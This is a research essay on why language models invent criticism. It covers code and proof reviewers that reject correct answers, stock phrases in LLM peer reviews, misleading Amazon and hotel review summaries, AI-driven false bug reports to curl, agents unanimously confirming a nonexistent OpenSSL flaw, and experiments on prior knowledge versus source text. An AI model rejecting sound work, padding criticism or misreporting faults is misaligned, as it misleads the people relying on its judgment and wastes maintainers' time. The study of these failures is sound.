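| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 | 18 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

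Gemini caught the most errors but also rejected 35% of its own correct answers. In 15 of those 18 cases, it kept its original answer despite the criticism, and in the other three it changed to a wrong one. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, the final score would have been 43, worse than with no review. The damage was small because Gemini usually kept its original answers, and a solver that revised more often in response to the criticism would have done worse.

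Gemini's false rejections are hard to attribute to inability, because it had just solved those problems. But to keep within a usage limit, Tanveer showed reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, with a marker in place of the earlier steps. A reviewer could easily mistake a missing step for a gap in the argument. Solutions were cut the same way for gpt-oss-20b, which rejected only one correct answer, although 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances.

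### Models also miss real errors

Models often miss real errors, so they don't simply object to everything. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors into machine-learning papers accepted by a leading conference. Each error undermined one of the paper's main claims. Five models then read the altered papers and listed up to ten passages as erroneous, with the most serious first.

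GPT-5 did best, but it listed the inserted error in only 39.1% of the 713 papers and ranked it first in only 9.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 21.5% of the errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 19.8%. GPT-5 listed an average of between eight and nine passages per paper. In the 61% of papers where it missed the inserted error, everything it listed was about something else.

Some of those other passages may have contained real mistakes. Every paper in the test also had an inserted error, so the results don't measure how many faults a model would list for a sound paper. To make the test hard, the researchers discarded errors that a model could find again after writing them, which helped reduce GPT-5's 9,154 errors to 468. The tested models, all from 2025, would have caught more errors in an ordinary sample, and current models would probably do better still.

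Xi and colleagues also cite a smaller benchmark called SPOT, for which Son and colleagues (2025) collected 91 human-confirmed errors from 83 real papers. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list. Some of the other 94% may be real, but the papers would have to contain a remarkable number of undiscovered errors for most of them to be.

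In 2024, OpenAI described a trade-off between missed and invented errors in CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 it trained to criticise code. Human trainers inserted bugs into programs, so the researchers knew what there was to find. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented more. The researchers could make the system catch more real bugs by adjusting how strongly it favoured longer critiques, but it then invented more bugs too. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

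### Can the models simply not tell?

The results on missed errors support a simpler explanation of all the findings above. Models may be unable to check difficult work reliably, so they sometimes pass faulty work and sometimes reject correct work. On this view, invented faults are ordinary mistakes and need not be caused by the request for criticism.

Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception, can test this. It separates a judge's ability to tell faulty work from correct work from the judge's threshold for calling something faulty. Let H be the share of faulty programs that a model rejects and F the share of correct programs that it rejects. The measure of ability is

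d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into the corresponding position on a standard bell curve. A model that rejects faulty and correct programs equally often has a d′ of 0, however strict it is. A stricter threshold raises both H and F but leaves d′ the same.

When asked only for a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o rejected 97.6% of the faulty HumanEval programs and 26.2% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well it told the two apart) of 2.6. A model with the same d′ but no bias towards rejection would have made each kind of mistake about 10% of the time. GPT-4o instead rejected correct programs at more than ten times the rate at which it accepted faulty ones. Limited ability alone does not explain this imbalance, which appeared even with a plain question.

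The longer request mostly changed the threshold. Between the shortest request and the fullest, d′ went:

- from 2.6 to 2.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5
- from 2.0 to 2.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash
- from 1.9 to 1.7 for Mistral Small 3.1
- from 0.8 to 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B

GPT-4o rejected every faulty program under the fullest request, so its d′ has no exact value, but a standard correction puts it at about 2.1. GPT-4o may therefore have become somewhat worse at telling faulty programs from correct ones, while the other four models changed little. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the strength of a model's evidence for a fault follows bell curves of equal width for faulty and correct programs.

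Ability still matters a great deal, because a model with a high d′ can be strict without rejecting much correct work. A model like Llama 3.1 8B, which could barely tell correct programs from buggy ones, can catch more bugs only by rejecting nearly everything.

Llama's results also suggest that inability is not the whole explanation. As Tanveer's reviewer, it could solve almost none of the problems, yet it rejected no correct answers and accepted nearly all the wrong ones. As Jin and Chen's reviewer, it rejected most of the correct programs. Llama struggled with both tasks but erred in opposite directions, so something other than inability must have determined the direction, whether the request, the subject or the model's exposure to each kind of review in training. Tanveer also found that Llama behaved differently under a longer version of the prompt, which suggests that the request had some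 influence.

The saved notes provide the best evidence that the model could recognise sound arguments, because they changed neither the arguments nor the request. Fable 5 asserted flaws in at most 4% of the sound arguments without a note and in 53.9% with one. A model that couldn't recognise a sound argument would have done badly in both conditions. GPT-4o's explanations provide weaker evidence of the same kind. Jin and Chen found 61 cases, only about 2% of its explanations, in which the explanation contradicted the verdict. In 93% of those cases, GPT-4o rejected the program and then argued that it was correct, so it plainly had the right analysis but still gave the wrong verdict.

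#### Filling a slot, or being strict

If the request moves the threshold, it could do so by leaving a space to fill with a fault or by implying that the user wants a strict reviewer. The fullest request about the programs asked for an explanation and a fix only after a "no", so a "yes" left two of the three steps blank. The intermediate request required an explanation after either verdict, so it left no such space.

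Slot-filling predicts more false rejections under the fullest request than under the intermediate one, and this held for four of the five models on all three collections. Requiring an explanation whatever the verdict raised false rejections in 8 of the 15 comparisons, lowered them in 6 and made no difference in 1. GPT-4o fits slot-filling less well, because about two-thirds of its increase on HumanEval came from the explanation requirement alone. That looks more like a response to a stricter tone than an attempt to fill a blank.

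Other results also count against a purely mechanical version of slot-filling. The models in the FLAWS experiment could list ten errors, but Gemini 2.5 Pro usually listed four and Claude Sonnet 4.5 five. A saved note had one of the largest effects, even though it creates no blank to fill. These results fit better with the idea that models respond to what the user seems to want, and that a blank space for faults is one strong hint among several.

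A cleaner experiment would require equal work after either verdict. For example, the model could trace the program through a test case after a "yes" and correct the code after a "no". If false rejections fell back towards the rate for the plain yes-or-no question, the steps left empty after a "yes" were probably responsible. If they stayed high, the model was probably treating a detailed request as a request to be harsh, and giving it something to write after a "yes" would not be enough to stop it inventing faults.

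## Observations of peer reviews, shopping summaries and bug reports

Researchers compare a model's review of a real paper with what people wrote about the same paper, because a real paper, unlike one with planted errors, has no list of faults to check the review against. This can expose criticism that a model repeats from paper to paper. But human reviewers miss things too, so a complaint that no human made isn't necessarily wrong.

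### Stock phrases in reviews of the same papers

Fichtl and colleagues, in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, using the versions the human reviewers had seen. They then searched the comments on weaknesses and suggestions for phrases that would suit almost any machine-learning paper, such as requests for real-world datasets or comparisons with more recent work. The table shows how often individual phrases appeared, from the rarest to the most common, along with the length of the reviews and the scores the reviewers gave.

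| Reviewer | Reviews containing a given stock phrase | Average length | Average score, accepted papers | Average score, rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 18% to 74% | 1,893 words | 8.00 | 8.03 |
| Qwen3 | 4% to 48% | 2,579 words | 7.95 | 7.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0% to 16% | 3,447 words | 7.29 | 6.41 |
| Human reviewers | At most 7% | 454 words | 5.18 | 3.65 |

The models used these phrases even though the prompt told them to avoid boilerplate and list only their least generic points.

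The comparison with single human reviews is a little unfair, because a longer review has more room for any given phrase. Each paper had nearly four human reviews on average, totalling about 1,700 words, close to the length of one Llama review. No phrase appeared in more than 14 of the 192 human reviews. Even if those 14 reviews were all of different papers, they would cover only 28% of the papers. Llama's most common phrase appeared in its reviews of 74% of the papers, and Qwen3's in 48%. GPT-5's figure of 16% is below the 28% maximum for human reviewers, although its reviews were twice as long as a paper's human reviews combined.

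Counting phrases can overcount or undercount stock criticism. Some papers do lack an analysis of how their settings affect the results, in which case the complaint is fair, and a model can make the same complaint in words that the search doesn't catch. GPT-5's reviews at least drew on the papers, averaging 42 references to numbered sections and 34 to numbered tables, while Llama's had almost none. But human reviews had less than one of each, so references don't reliably show whether a criticism is stock or correct.

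Llama's praise was as formulaic as its criticism. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of its 50 reviews, compared with 44 of the 192 human reviews. One of its reviews of a *Nature Communications* paper ended with 64 short sentences of praise in a row. We would expect this from a model that fills a review with whatever reviews usually contain, and excessive harshness does not easily explain it.

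#### An ethics question that allowed "no"

The ICLR form also asked about ethical problems and offered "No ethics review needed" as one of the answers. Llama's median answer was 23 characters long, the same length as that phrase. Qwen3's was 1,089 characters long and contained a restatement of the conference's ethics policy and a lengthy argument that the paper needed no ethics review.

Qwen3 therefore filled the space without inventing a problem, which is evidence that a field for faults doesn't always produce one. The ready-made "no" probably helped. But reviewers rarely raise ethical problems, so a model relying on its prior would have answered "no" anyway. A field for weaknesses, however, usually doesn't offer "no" as an option, and reviewers nearly always find something to put in it.

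### Does the criticism change with the paper?

A reviewer who responds to the paper should give a bad one a lower score. Llama gave accepted papers an average of 8.00 and rejected papers 8.03, so its scores were practically unrelated to the conference's decisions. The gap between the two groups was 0.09 points for Qwen3, 0.87 for GPT-5 and 1.53 for the human reviewers. The conference used the human reviewers' scores to make its decisions, so comparing GPT-5 with them makes its result look worse than it is. That advantage doesn't explain why Llama scored the two groups almost the same.

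A model could give every paper the same score and still criticise each one differently. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) covers the criticism itself. The researchers selected 1,683 papers on which human reviewers had largely agreed and sorted them into good, borderline and weak. They then used software to count the scientific concepts in each review, such as methods, tasks and measures.

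Human criticism contained 50% more concepts for weak papers than for good ones. GPT-4o's contained 5.7% more, and the other four models followed a similar pattern. These results would be expected if the heading "Weaknesses" determined how much a model wrote under it and the paper had little influence.

These results are not proof, because a count of concepts doesn't measure how serious the criticism is. A model could write three points about every paper and still reserve the serious ones for the weak papers. The human figure also partly reflects the study's design, since the same reviewers scored each paper and listed its weaknesses. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026.

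Newer models do respond to quality, at least in their scores. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR papers. The conference had rejected 100 of the papers, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks, which are rarer. GPT-5.4 and Claude each gave rejected papers a median score of 4 and accepted papers a median of 6. Gemini's medians were 6 and 8.

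Human reviewers scored the talks significantly higher than the posters, with medians of 6.5 and 5.33, but none of the three models did. The researchers compared a single review from each model with the average of several human reviews. An average is less noisy and can fall between the steps of the scale, so some of the difference may come from the method.

The prompt in this study specified "one or more weaknesses", so even the best of the 300 papers had to receive at least one. The study can't show whether a model would have listed none if allowed to.

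Models also differ in whether they score papers more generously or more harshly than people do. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers. Most of the models gave higher scores than the humans, and Llama 3.3 70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher on a ten-point scale. But GPT-5.4 scored the ICLR papers about half a point lower.

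### Which weaknesses models repeat

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez also grouped the criticisms by similarity into 14 themes. The models criticized weak or missing comparisons with baselines (the existing methods that a new one has to beat) more often than people did, but criticized the amount of computation a method needs less often.

Li, Xiong and colleagues sorted criticisms by topic and found that nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than human reviewers did. The gap was 15 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 20 for GPT-5 mini. Several models devoted a larger share than humans to reproducibility (whether the paper gives enough detail for others to repeat the work), with GPT-4.1 mini 13 points higher.

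The models also tended to recommend more work. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, GPT-5 attached a recommendation to every weakness, while human reviewers did so for 69% of theirs. New experiments made up 31% of GPT-5's recommendations and 21% of the human ones. Human reviewers were more likely to ask for an explanation.

A reviewer can easily ask for another baseline, another experiment or more detail, because no paper contains everything. A complaint about clarity usually comes from a reader who got lost on a particular page, and models may not get lost in the same places. This would explain why models ask for additions more often than they criticise clarity, and it fits the idea that they draw stock criticism from a prior.

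Models could, however, emphasize different topics than human reviewers without inventing any criticism. A model might raise reproducibility more often because it checks for missing details more thoroughly than a person does. The difference could also come from the prompt, since Li, Xiong and colleagues asked their models to assess each paper on six topics, including reproducibility, and a model that wrote something under each would distribute its comments differently from human reviewers. Deciding between these explanations would require checking each complaint against the paper to see whether the baseline or detail was really missing, which counts of themes and topics don't show.

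#### How an automatic judge rated the reviews

Fichtl and colleagues also gave GPT-5 each ICLR review along with the paper and asked it to rate the review's quality out of 7. GPT-5 gave its own reviews an average of 6.7, Qwen3's 5.8, Llama's 3.5 and the human reviews 3.5.

Llama's reviews were full of stock phrases and its scores were uninformative, yet its reviews tied with the human ones. The judge had instructions to give the lowest rating to a review that could apply to any paper. But the instructions also rewarded reviews that covered every required aspect and offered advice on each criticism, which the models did more consistently than people.

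This gives some support to the scoring argument. A developer who trained a model with such a judge would reward it for writing something under every heading. But GPT-5 was the only judge and was grading its own work, so its high rating of itself is weak evidence. The tie between Llama and the human reviewers is stronger evidence, because there is no obvious reason GPT-5 would favour Llama.

### Criticism that no human recorded

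Human reviews have been the standard so far, but an incomplete one. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for limitations a paper's authors have not admitted. To test it, the researchers collected criticisms of 100 papers from peer reviews and later papers. About 40% of the system's criticisms matched one of these.

The researchers then read 100 of the criticisms that matched nothing and classified them:

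- 40 were real limitations but more specific than anything on record.
- 27 were plausible limitations that nobody had recorded.
- 20 repeated something the authors had already admitted.
- 13 were wrong, for example because they cited invented numbers.

By this count, 67% of the unmatched criticisms were valid or plausibly valid. If the sample is typical, about 40 of every 100 criticisms the system makes match the record, 24 are valid but more specific, 16 are plausible, 12 are already known and 8 are wrong. A researcher who treated every unmatched criticism as invented would estimate the error rate at 60%, when it might be 8%.

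I would trust the 40 more than the 27. A criticism counted as plausible if it held up on inspection, and stock criticism usually does because its complaints are often true. The researchers were also judging their own system and acknowledge that this could have biased the result. With a sample of 100, sampling error alone means the true share of wrong criticisms could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%.

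#### A system built to drop weak objections

The 67% figure also doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot. In Tree-of-Concerns, one copy of a model raises an objection and has to support it with a quotation. Another copy answers on behalf of the paper's authors, and the first must then refine the objection or withdraw it. The critic's instructions are to leave the evidence blank if it can't find a concrete concern. About 14% of the lines of criticism ended without a valid objection. On a purely theoretical paper, for instance, the critic responsible for experimental methods responded that it had no objection.

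When the researchers simply asked the same model for a paper's unstated limitations, only 14% of its criticisms matched the record. A panel of two people and two models rated these criticisms 2.6 out of 5 for specificity, compared with 4.0 for the full system's. The researchers did not classify the plain model's unmatched criticisms, so how many were valid is unknown.

Even the full system shows signs of finding what it was told to look for. Each of its five critics has its own subject, and one looks only for fairness problems. Fairness made up 18.5% of the system's criticisms but 0.9% of those on record. The researchers see this as correcting a blind spot among human reviewers, and they may be right, since reviewers do seem to neglect fairness. But a critic with no other job will tend to find fairness problems whether or not the paper has any worth mentioning. Allowing the critic to withdraw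 reduces that pressure but does not remove it.

Only 62% of the quotations appeared word for word in the paper, even though the system was told never to make one up. The researchers attribute this to the system combining several passages into a paraphrase. That may be right, but a reader can't verify a paraphrase with a text search, which was the main benefit of asking for quotations.

The system also worked from at most 12,000 characters of each paper, or roughly 2,000 words, which is a poor basis for claiming that something is missing. In some of the 13 wrong criticisms, it claimed that baselines were missing when they were in the supplementary tables.

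#### Long lists and lucky matches

GPT-5's reviews provide a second reason not to dismiss unmatched criticism. Fichtl and colleagues split each review into separate concerns and found a median of 36 in GPT-5's reviews and 11 in human ones. On the ICLR papers, a GPT-5 review covered 52% of the concerns human reviewers raised, while a single human review covered 27% of the concerns raised by the other reviewers.

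A longer list will match more items by chance, so for each paper the researchers took samples from GPT-5's list that were only as long as an average human reviewer's list. GPT-5's coverage then fell to about the human level.

That removes GPT-5's advantage, but the result is still good. If most of the 36 concerns had been padding, a random 11 of them should have matched far fewer human concerns than a real reviewer's 11 did. GPT-5 also covered 46% of the concerns classed as essential and only 12% of the minor ones, so the matches weren't mainly trivial.

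Agreement between the model and a human reviewer doesn't prove that the paper supports a criticism, because requesting more baselines may be a habit of both. To guard against this, the study counted a match only when both made the same specific point, and it gave the judge the full paper. The judge was GPT-5.5, which is closely related to the model under test, and the study reports no systematic human check of its decisions.

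The length of the list is a problem for an author even if its quality is ordinary. Someone who receives 36 concerns has more than three times as many to check as someone who receives 11, and the list doesn't show which ones the paper has already dealt with.

### Shopping summaries that inflate rare complaints

Amazon began putting AI summaries of customer reviews on its product pages in August 2023. That December, a Bloomberg report, *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023), compared dozens of them with the reviews underneath. These are four of its examples:

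| Product | Customer ratings | Customers with the complaint | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | More than 500 | 4, about ease of use | Yes |
| Tennis balls | More than 4,300 | 7, about the smell | Yes |
| Mason jars | More than 3,000 | 16, about rusting lids | Yes |
| Backpack | 21,315 | More than 900, about cheap straps | No |

Every complaint in these summaries appeared in the source, as in the headphone summary, where one reviewer's sore head became "users complain that the headband pinches". The jar summary mentioned that "some customers" had reported rust, which was true of 16 people. But a shopper who reads three sentences, one of them about a fault, will probably think the fault is more common than one in 200.

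The shares are somewhat misleading because many customers leave a star rating without writing anything, so seven complaints about smell would be a larger share of the written reviews than of the 4,300 ratings. Even so, frequency clearly doesn't determine which complaints appear in the summaries, since they mention 7 about one product and omit 900 about another.

The summaries may have followed a pattern of praise and then a reservation. The board game and jar summaries both included a sentence beginning "However, some". If a model has learned that pattern, it will include a reservation even when the reviews contain only a handful. This is a guess based on two examples, and it doesn't explain why the backpack summary left out the straps.

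#### Who complains, and about what

Amazon told Bloomberg that it had heard "very few concerns" and that the summaries were increasing sales. Sellers have continued to object on Amazon's forum. In *AI reviews are misleading and damaging our brand*, a seller complained that the feature undermined the balanced presentation of products. An Amazon employee replied that the company's teams were trying to provide useful information and a consistent experience.

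Another post, *Urgent Need to Reevaluate AI Review Aggregation in "Customers Say" Section*, discusses a new product with a handful of reviews, one or two of them negative. The seller's worry is understandable, but this case differs from the tennis balls because two complaints in five reviews is 40%, and a summary that left them out would mislead shoppers.

These accounts show that the problem occurs, but not how often. Bloomberg did not report how many of its dozens of summaries were misleading, and reporters tend to publish the clearest examples. The forum posts are even more one-sided, because a seller whose summary exaggerates a fault has a reason to complain, while the maker of the backpack had every reason to keep quiet about the missing straps. The forum would therefore be full of complaints about exaggerated faults even if Amazon's summaries left out real faults far more often.

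Measuring the frequency would require choosing summaries at random, counting the reviews behind each complaint and looking for common complaints that the summaries left out. Amazon could do this easily. The measurement would have to be repeated whenever the company changed the system, and findings from 2023 are weak evidence about the summaries that shoppers see now.

#### Hotel summaries that sound too positive

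The best recent evidence from a commercial site suggests that AI summaries contain too much praise. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 customer reviews. VADER, a program that scores text from −1 to +1 by its positive and negative words, gave the summaries an average of 0.94 and the reviews 0.71.

Some of this gap may come from the measurement. Suppose nine guests write reviews that score 0.9 and a tenth writes one that scores −0.9, for an average of 0.72. An accurate summary would be mostly praise with one complaint, and it could still score around 0.9 because its positive words would far outnumber its negative ones. The gap would be almost 0.2 without any distortion, compared with the researchers' average gap of 0.23.

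The larger gaps of up to 0.45 for low-rated hotels are harder to explain in this way, and they would matter more to guests. The UC San Diego study of electronics reviews, which used a different method, found changes in both directions. Together, these results make it unlikely that review summaries are too critical in general. A summary could still be too positive overall and exaggerate one rare complaint, as it would if it contained nine compliments and a stray remark about the smell.

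### Reports of bugs that don't exist

An invented fault in a shopping summary loses a seller some business, and an invented software vulnerability takes up an expert's time. Someone has to investigate every security report that might be serious.

The case that attracted the most attention is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. From April 2019, the project ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting security flaws. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the scheme would end on January 31, 2026, to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting". *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) states that fewer than 5% of the reports were turning out to be real by then. Two months later, HackerOne paused a larger scheme, the Internet Bug Bounty, because AI had increased submissions beyond what it could handle.

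The 5% doesn't measure how often models invent flaws, because it covers reports by people as well as by models, and people decide what to send in. Flaws are also rare in software that experts have already searched, so false alarms can easily outnumber real finds. A model that found the only flaw in 1,000 pieces of code and wrongly reported flaws in 2% of the rest would produce 1 real report and about 20 false ones.

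According to LWN's account of a talk by Stenberg, he sees people as the real problem, because AI makes reports easy to produce and the hope of a payment encourages people to label every one critical. He tried requiring reporters to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. Banning them failed because they could open new accounts.

The same tools also found real bugs. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* reports that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, and adds that nobody can determine what share of the AI-generated reports were nonsense. Good and bad reports may both come from someone asking a model to find a flaw, and the difference is often whether that person checked the answer before sending it.

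#### Unanimous and wrong

Checking a finding with more models isn't always enough. Agarwal spent 31 days using teams of AI agents (models that can carry out a series of steps on their own) to look for defects in seven software projects and technical standards. In an early search of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the agents reported a security flaw. All ten agents assigned to review it, including a senior one acting as arbiter, confirmed it. Agarwal says more than 80 agents in that search endorsed the flaw, but the detailed account describes only those ten reviewing it.

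The flaw did not exist. Another agent, starting from scratch, compiled the software and ran a short test, which showed that the software didn't behave as the other agents had assumed.

The ten reviewers shared one mistaken assumption about how the software worked, so the other nine opinions added almost nothing to the first. If their mistakes had been independent, all ten would have been fooled only about once in a thousand cases, even if each had a 50% chance of being fooled. Agarwal blames priors that the agents had in common from their training. I find that plausible, since this was a well-known type of flaw in encryption software and a model would expect to see it there. But the immediate cause was a faulty reasoning step that nobody had tested, so this was at least as much a failed check as a case of stock criticism.

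The agents also unanimously dismissed a real flaw in a different library because they thought nobody could trigger it in practice. The finding was kept only because Agarwal overruled them after an agent with a different task found a realistic way to trigger the flaw.

Telling agents to look for objections had not prevented the OpenSSL mistake, since some of the agents that endorsed the flaw had been assigned to argue against it. Agarwal therefore began to require a practical test before reporting any security flaw. Over the project, the agents rejected about 135 of 171 suspected flaws. Most of those were probably false alarms, but rejections can be wrong too, as with the real flaw that the agents had dismissed. Agarwal worked alone and kept changing the method, so we can't tell from the project how much each safeguard helped.

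Running the software settled the matter here, as it did for the programs that models wrongly rejected in Jin and Chen's experiment. Peer reviewers seldom have such a conclusive test, and none exists for whether a paper needed another baseline.

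## Measurements inside the model: prior expectations against the source

Comparing finished reviews shows that models repeat themselves, but not whether a particular complaint came from the paper or from the model's prior expectations. Researchers can separate the two by asking about things the model has already learned, controlling what the source contains and, in open models, measuring the internal activity that produces the answer. Nearly all of this work uses short factual questions and none of it tests criticism, so applying it to a list of cons is partly guesswork.

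### Sources that contradict the prior

Researchers can test a model's prior expectations against the source by giving it a text that contradicts what it learned in training. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name, date or number. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

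They measured this tendency with a memorisation ratio:

M = o / (o + s)

Here o is how often the model kept the original answer and s is how often it adopted the substitute. A model that kept the original on 30 questions, adopted the substitute on 50 and gave some other answer on 20 would have a ratio of 30/80, or 0.375. In the experiments, a model trained on general-knowledge questions kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions kept it up to 75% of the time. Larger models had higher ratios.

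*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied how far the false answer in a document was from the truth. In one example, the maximum daily dose of a drug was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It accepted a document that gave 30 or 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. The prior worked as a plausibility check, which a stock criticism such as "battery life could be better" would pass for almost any headphones.

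GPT-4o kept a wrong prior answer only 4.1% of the time when the document was correct. When its prior answer was correct and the document was wrong, it adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time.

Newer models follow a document even more readily, unless something in the conversation gives them a reason not to. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models in three situations, giving them a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

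| Model | False sentence, then the question | Model answers first, then sees the false sentence | Model told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

One instruction reversed the result for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. This matters for requests about drawbacks because "What are the cons of these headphones?" doesn't specify whether the model should use the reviews or what it learned about headphones in training. "What drawbacks do these reviewers mention?" makes clear that the answer should come from the reviews.

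Smaller changes in wording can matter as much. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models again tended to rely more on memory. But in one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. A model therefore has no fixed balance between prior and source, and a result from one wording may not hold for another.

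There is some evidence that reading a source and recalling a fact depend on partly different activity inside the model. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) reports that scrambling part of the activity in four layers of Qwen3-8B cut how often the model favoured a contradicting passage from 88% to 37% on one set of questions. Its recall of facts without a passage fell by at most one percentage point. On a second set of contradicting passages, the rate fell only from 98% to 85%, so the separation is far from complete.

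### Sources that contain nothing on the point

Stock criticism usually arises in a different situation, when the source doesn't mention the feature at all. A reviewer's statement that the battery lasted forty hours contradicts the prior and gives the model something else to write, but if nobody mentions the battery, the model has no sentence to follow. The lack of complaints is still evidence against a fault, as the Bayes calculation showed, but the model has to infer that from the whole set of reviews. A model could therefore follow its source 99% of the time in Jeripity Venkata's test and still invent drawbacks.

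Some benchmarks now distinguish between these situations. *CUB* (2025) labels texts as relevant, conflicting or irrelevant, and *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests passages that lack the answer separately from passages that contain a false one.

A page that lacks the answer makes models more cautious. In *CLADE* (2026), three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters abstained 28.5 percentage points more often with such a page than with no page. But when the page gave the general category of the answer but not the answer itself, the increase was only 14.7 points, and many of the extra answers were wrong. In one case, all five models tested picked a specific kind of bacterial pneumonia instead of abstaining.

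The equivalent for headphones would be a review that mentions "a couple of small niggles" without saying what they are. A model could easily invent a complaint about the battery to fill the gap.

Related material can have a similar effect even when it doesn't touch on the answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that a model refused to answer 95% of the time when given random legal passages, but only 74% to 77% of the time when search software had picked on-topic passages that lacked the evidence. Twenty headphone reviews that mention no faults are like the second set of passages, very close to the topic but without the evidence.

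#### A confident earlier answer

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested false statements against both kinds of source. They took hard research questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory. They put the wrong answer into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply ("The answer is..."), supplied passages and asked again. The models could not search for more passages in this part of the study.

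The passages either contained the right answer or were neutral, meaning they covered a related topic but contained neither the right nor the wrong answer. The table shows how often each model repeated its wrong answer. The last column covers only the neutral passages and compares how often each model abstained with and without the earlier reply.

| Model | Repeated the wrong answer, neutral passages | Repeated the wrong answer, passages with the right answer | Change in abstention, neutral passages |
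|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 88.9% | 27.5% | −0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.0% | 3.0% | −6.7 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 0.6% | −31.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 37.9% | 2.1% | −6.7 points |

Passages containing the right answer almost eliminated the error in three of the four models, but the error remained common in all four when the passages were neutral. This result is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a model can follow a source that corrects it and still use its own guess when the source contains nothing relevant.

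Gemma changed the most. Without the earlier reply, it abstained on 383 of about 540 questions. With the reply included, it still abstained on 190 of those 383, repeated the wrong answer on 160, and gave a different wrong answer on 31. The other two responses failed. Nemotron almost never abstained even without the earlier reply, so its abstention could hardly fall.

Something similar could happen within a single answer, once a model has written "the main drawback is". But a confident claim doesn't always make a model less cautious. When a user insisted on a wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it, abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5. Refusing to confirm a claim counted as abstaining, which may explain part of the rise.

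Pagadala and colleagues planned the experiment in advance but decided to compare abstention rates only after seeing the main results. They took one response per question in each condition and used only questions the model had already got wrong, so the size of the effect could be quite different on ordinary questions.

### Why a gap is hard to notice

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can notice missing text. Each model received a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. A short program could do this task perfectly. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a score that penalises both overlooking removed lines and listing lines that were not removed.

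The models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. When the researchers inserted sentences from *Harry Potter* into the poems, three models scored nearly 99.5. On missing lines, the same three scored 73.5 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 32.8 (Llama 4 Maverick) and 30.2 (GPT-4.1 mini).

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. At each step, the model scores how well every earlier token matches what it is looking for, and converts the scores into weights:

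wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A token with a high score sᵢ gets a large weight wᵢ and contributes more to the next step. A missing line has no tokens, so it can't get a score. The weights always add up to 1, so they fall on the text that is there. For the shopper's request, that might be a reviewer's praise for the battery. A model could still learn that a lack of good matches means something is missing, so absence would be hard to detect but not impossible.

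In a test of this idea, putting a marker reading "missing line" at each gap raised average scores from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude, from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama and from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1 mini. On the poems, where the comparison with added lines is easiest, the marker made up about 53% of Claude's shortfall, 42% of Llama's and 29% of GPT-4.1 mini's.

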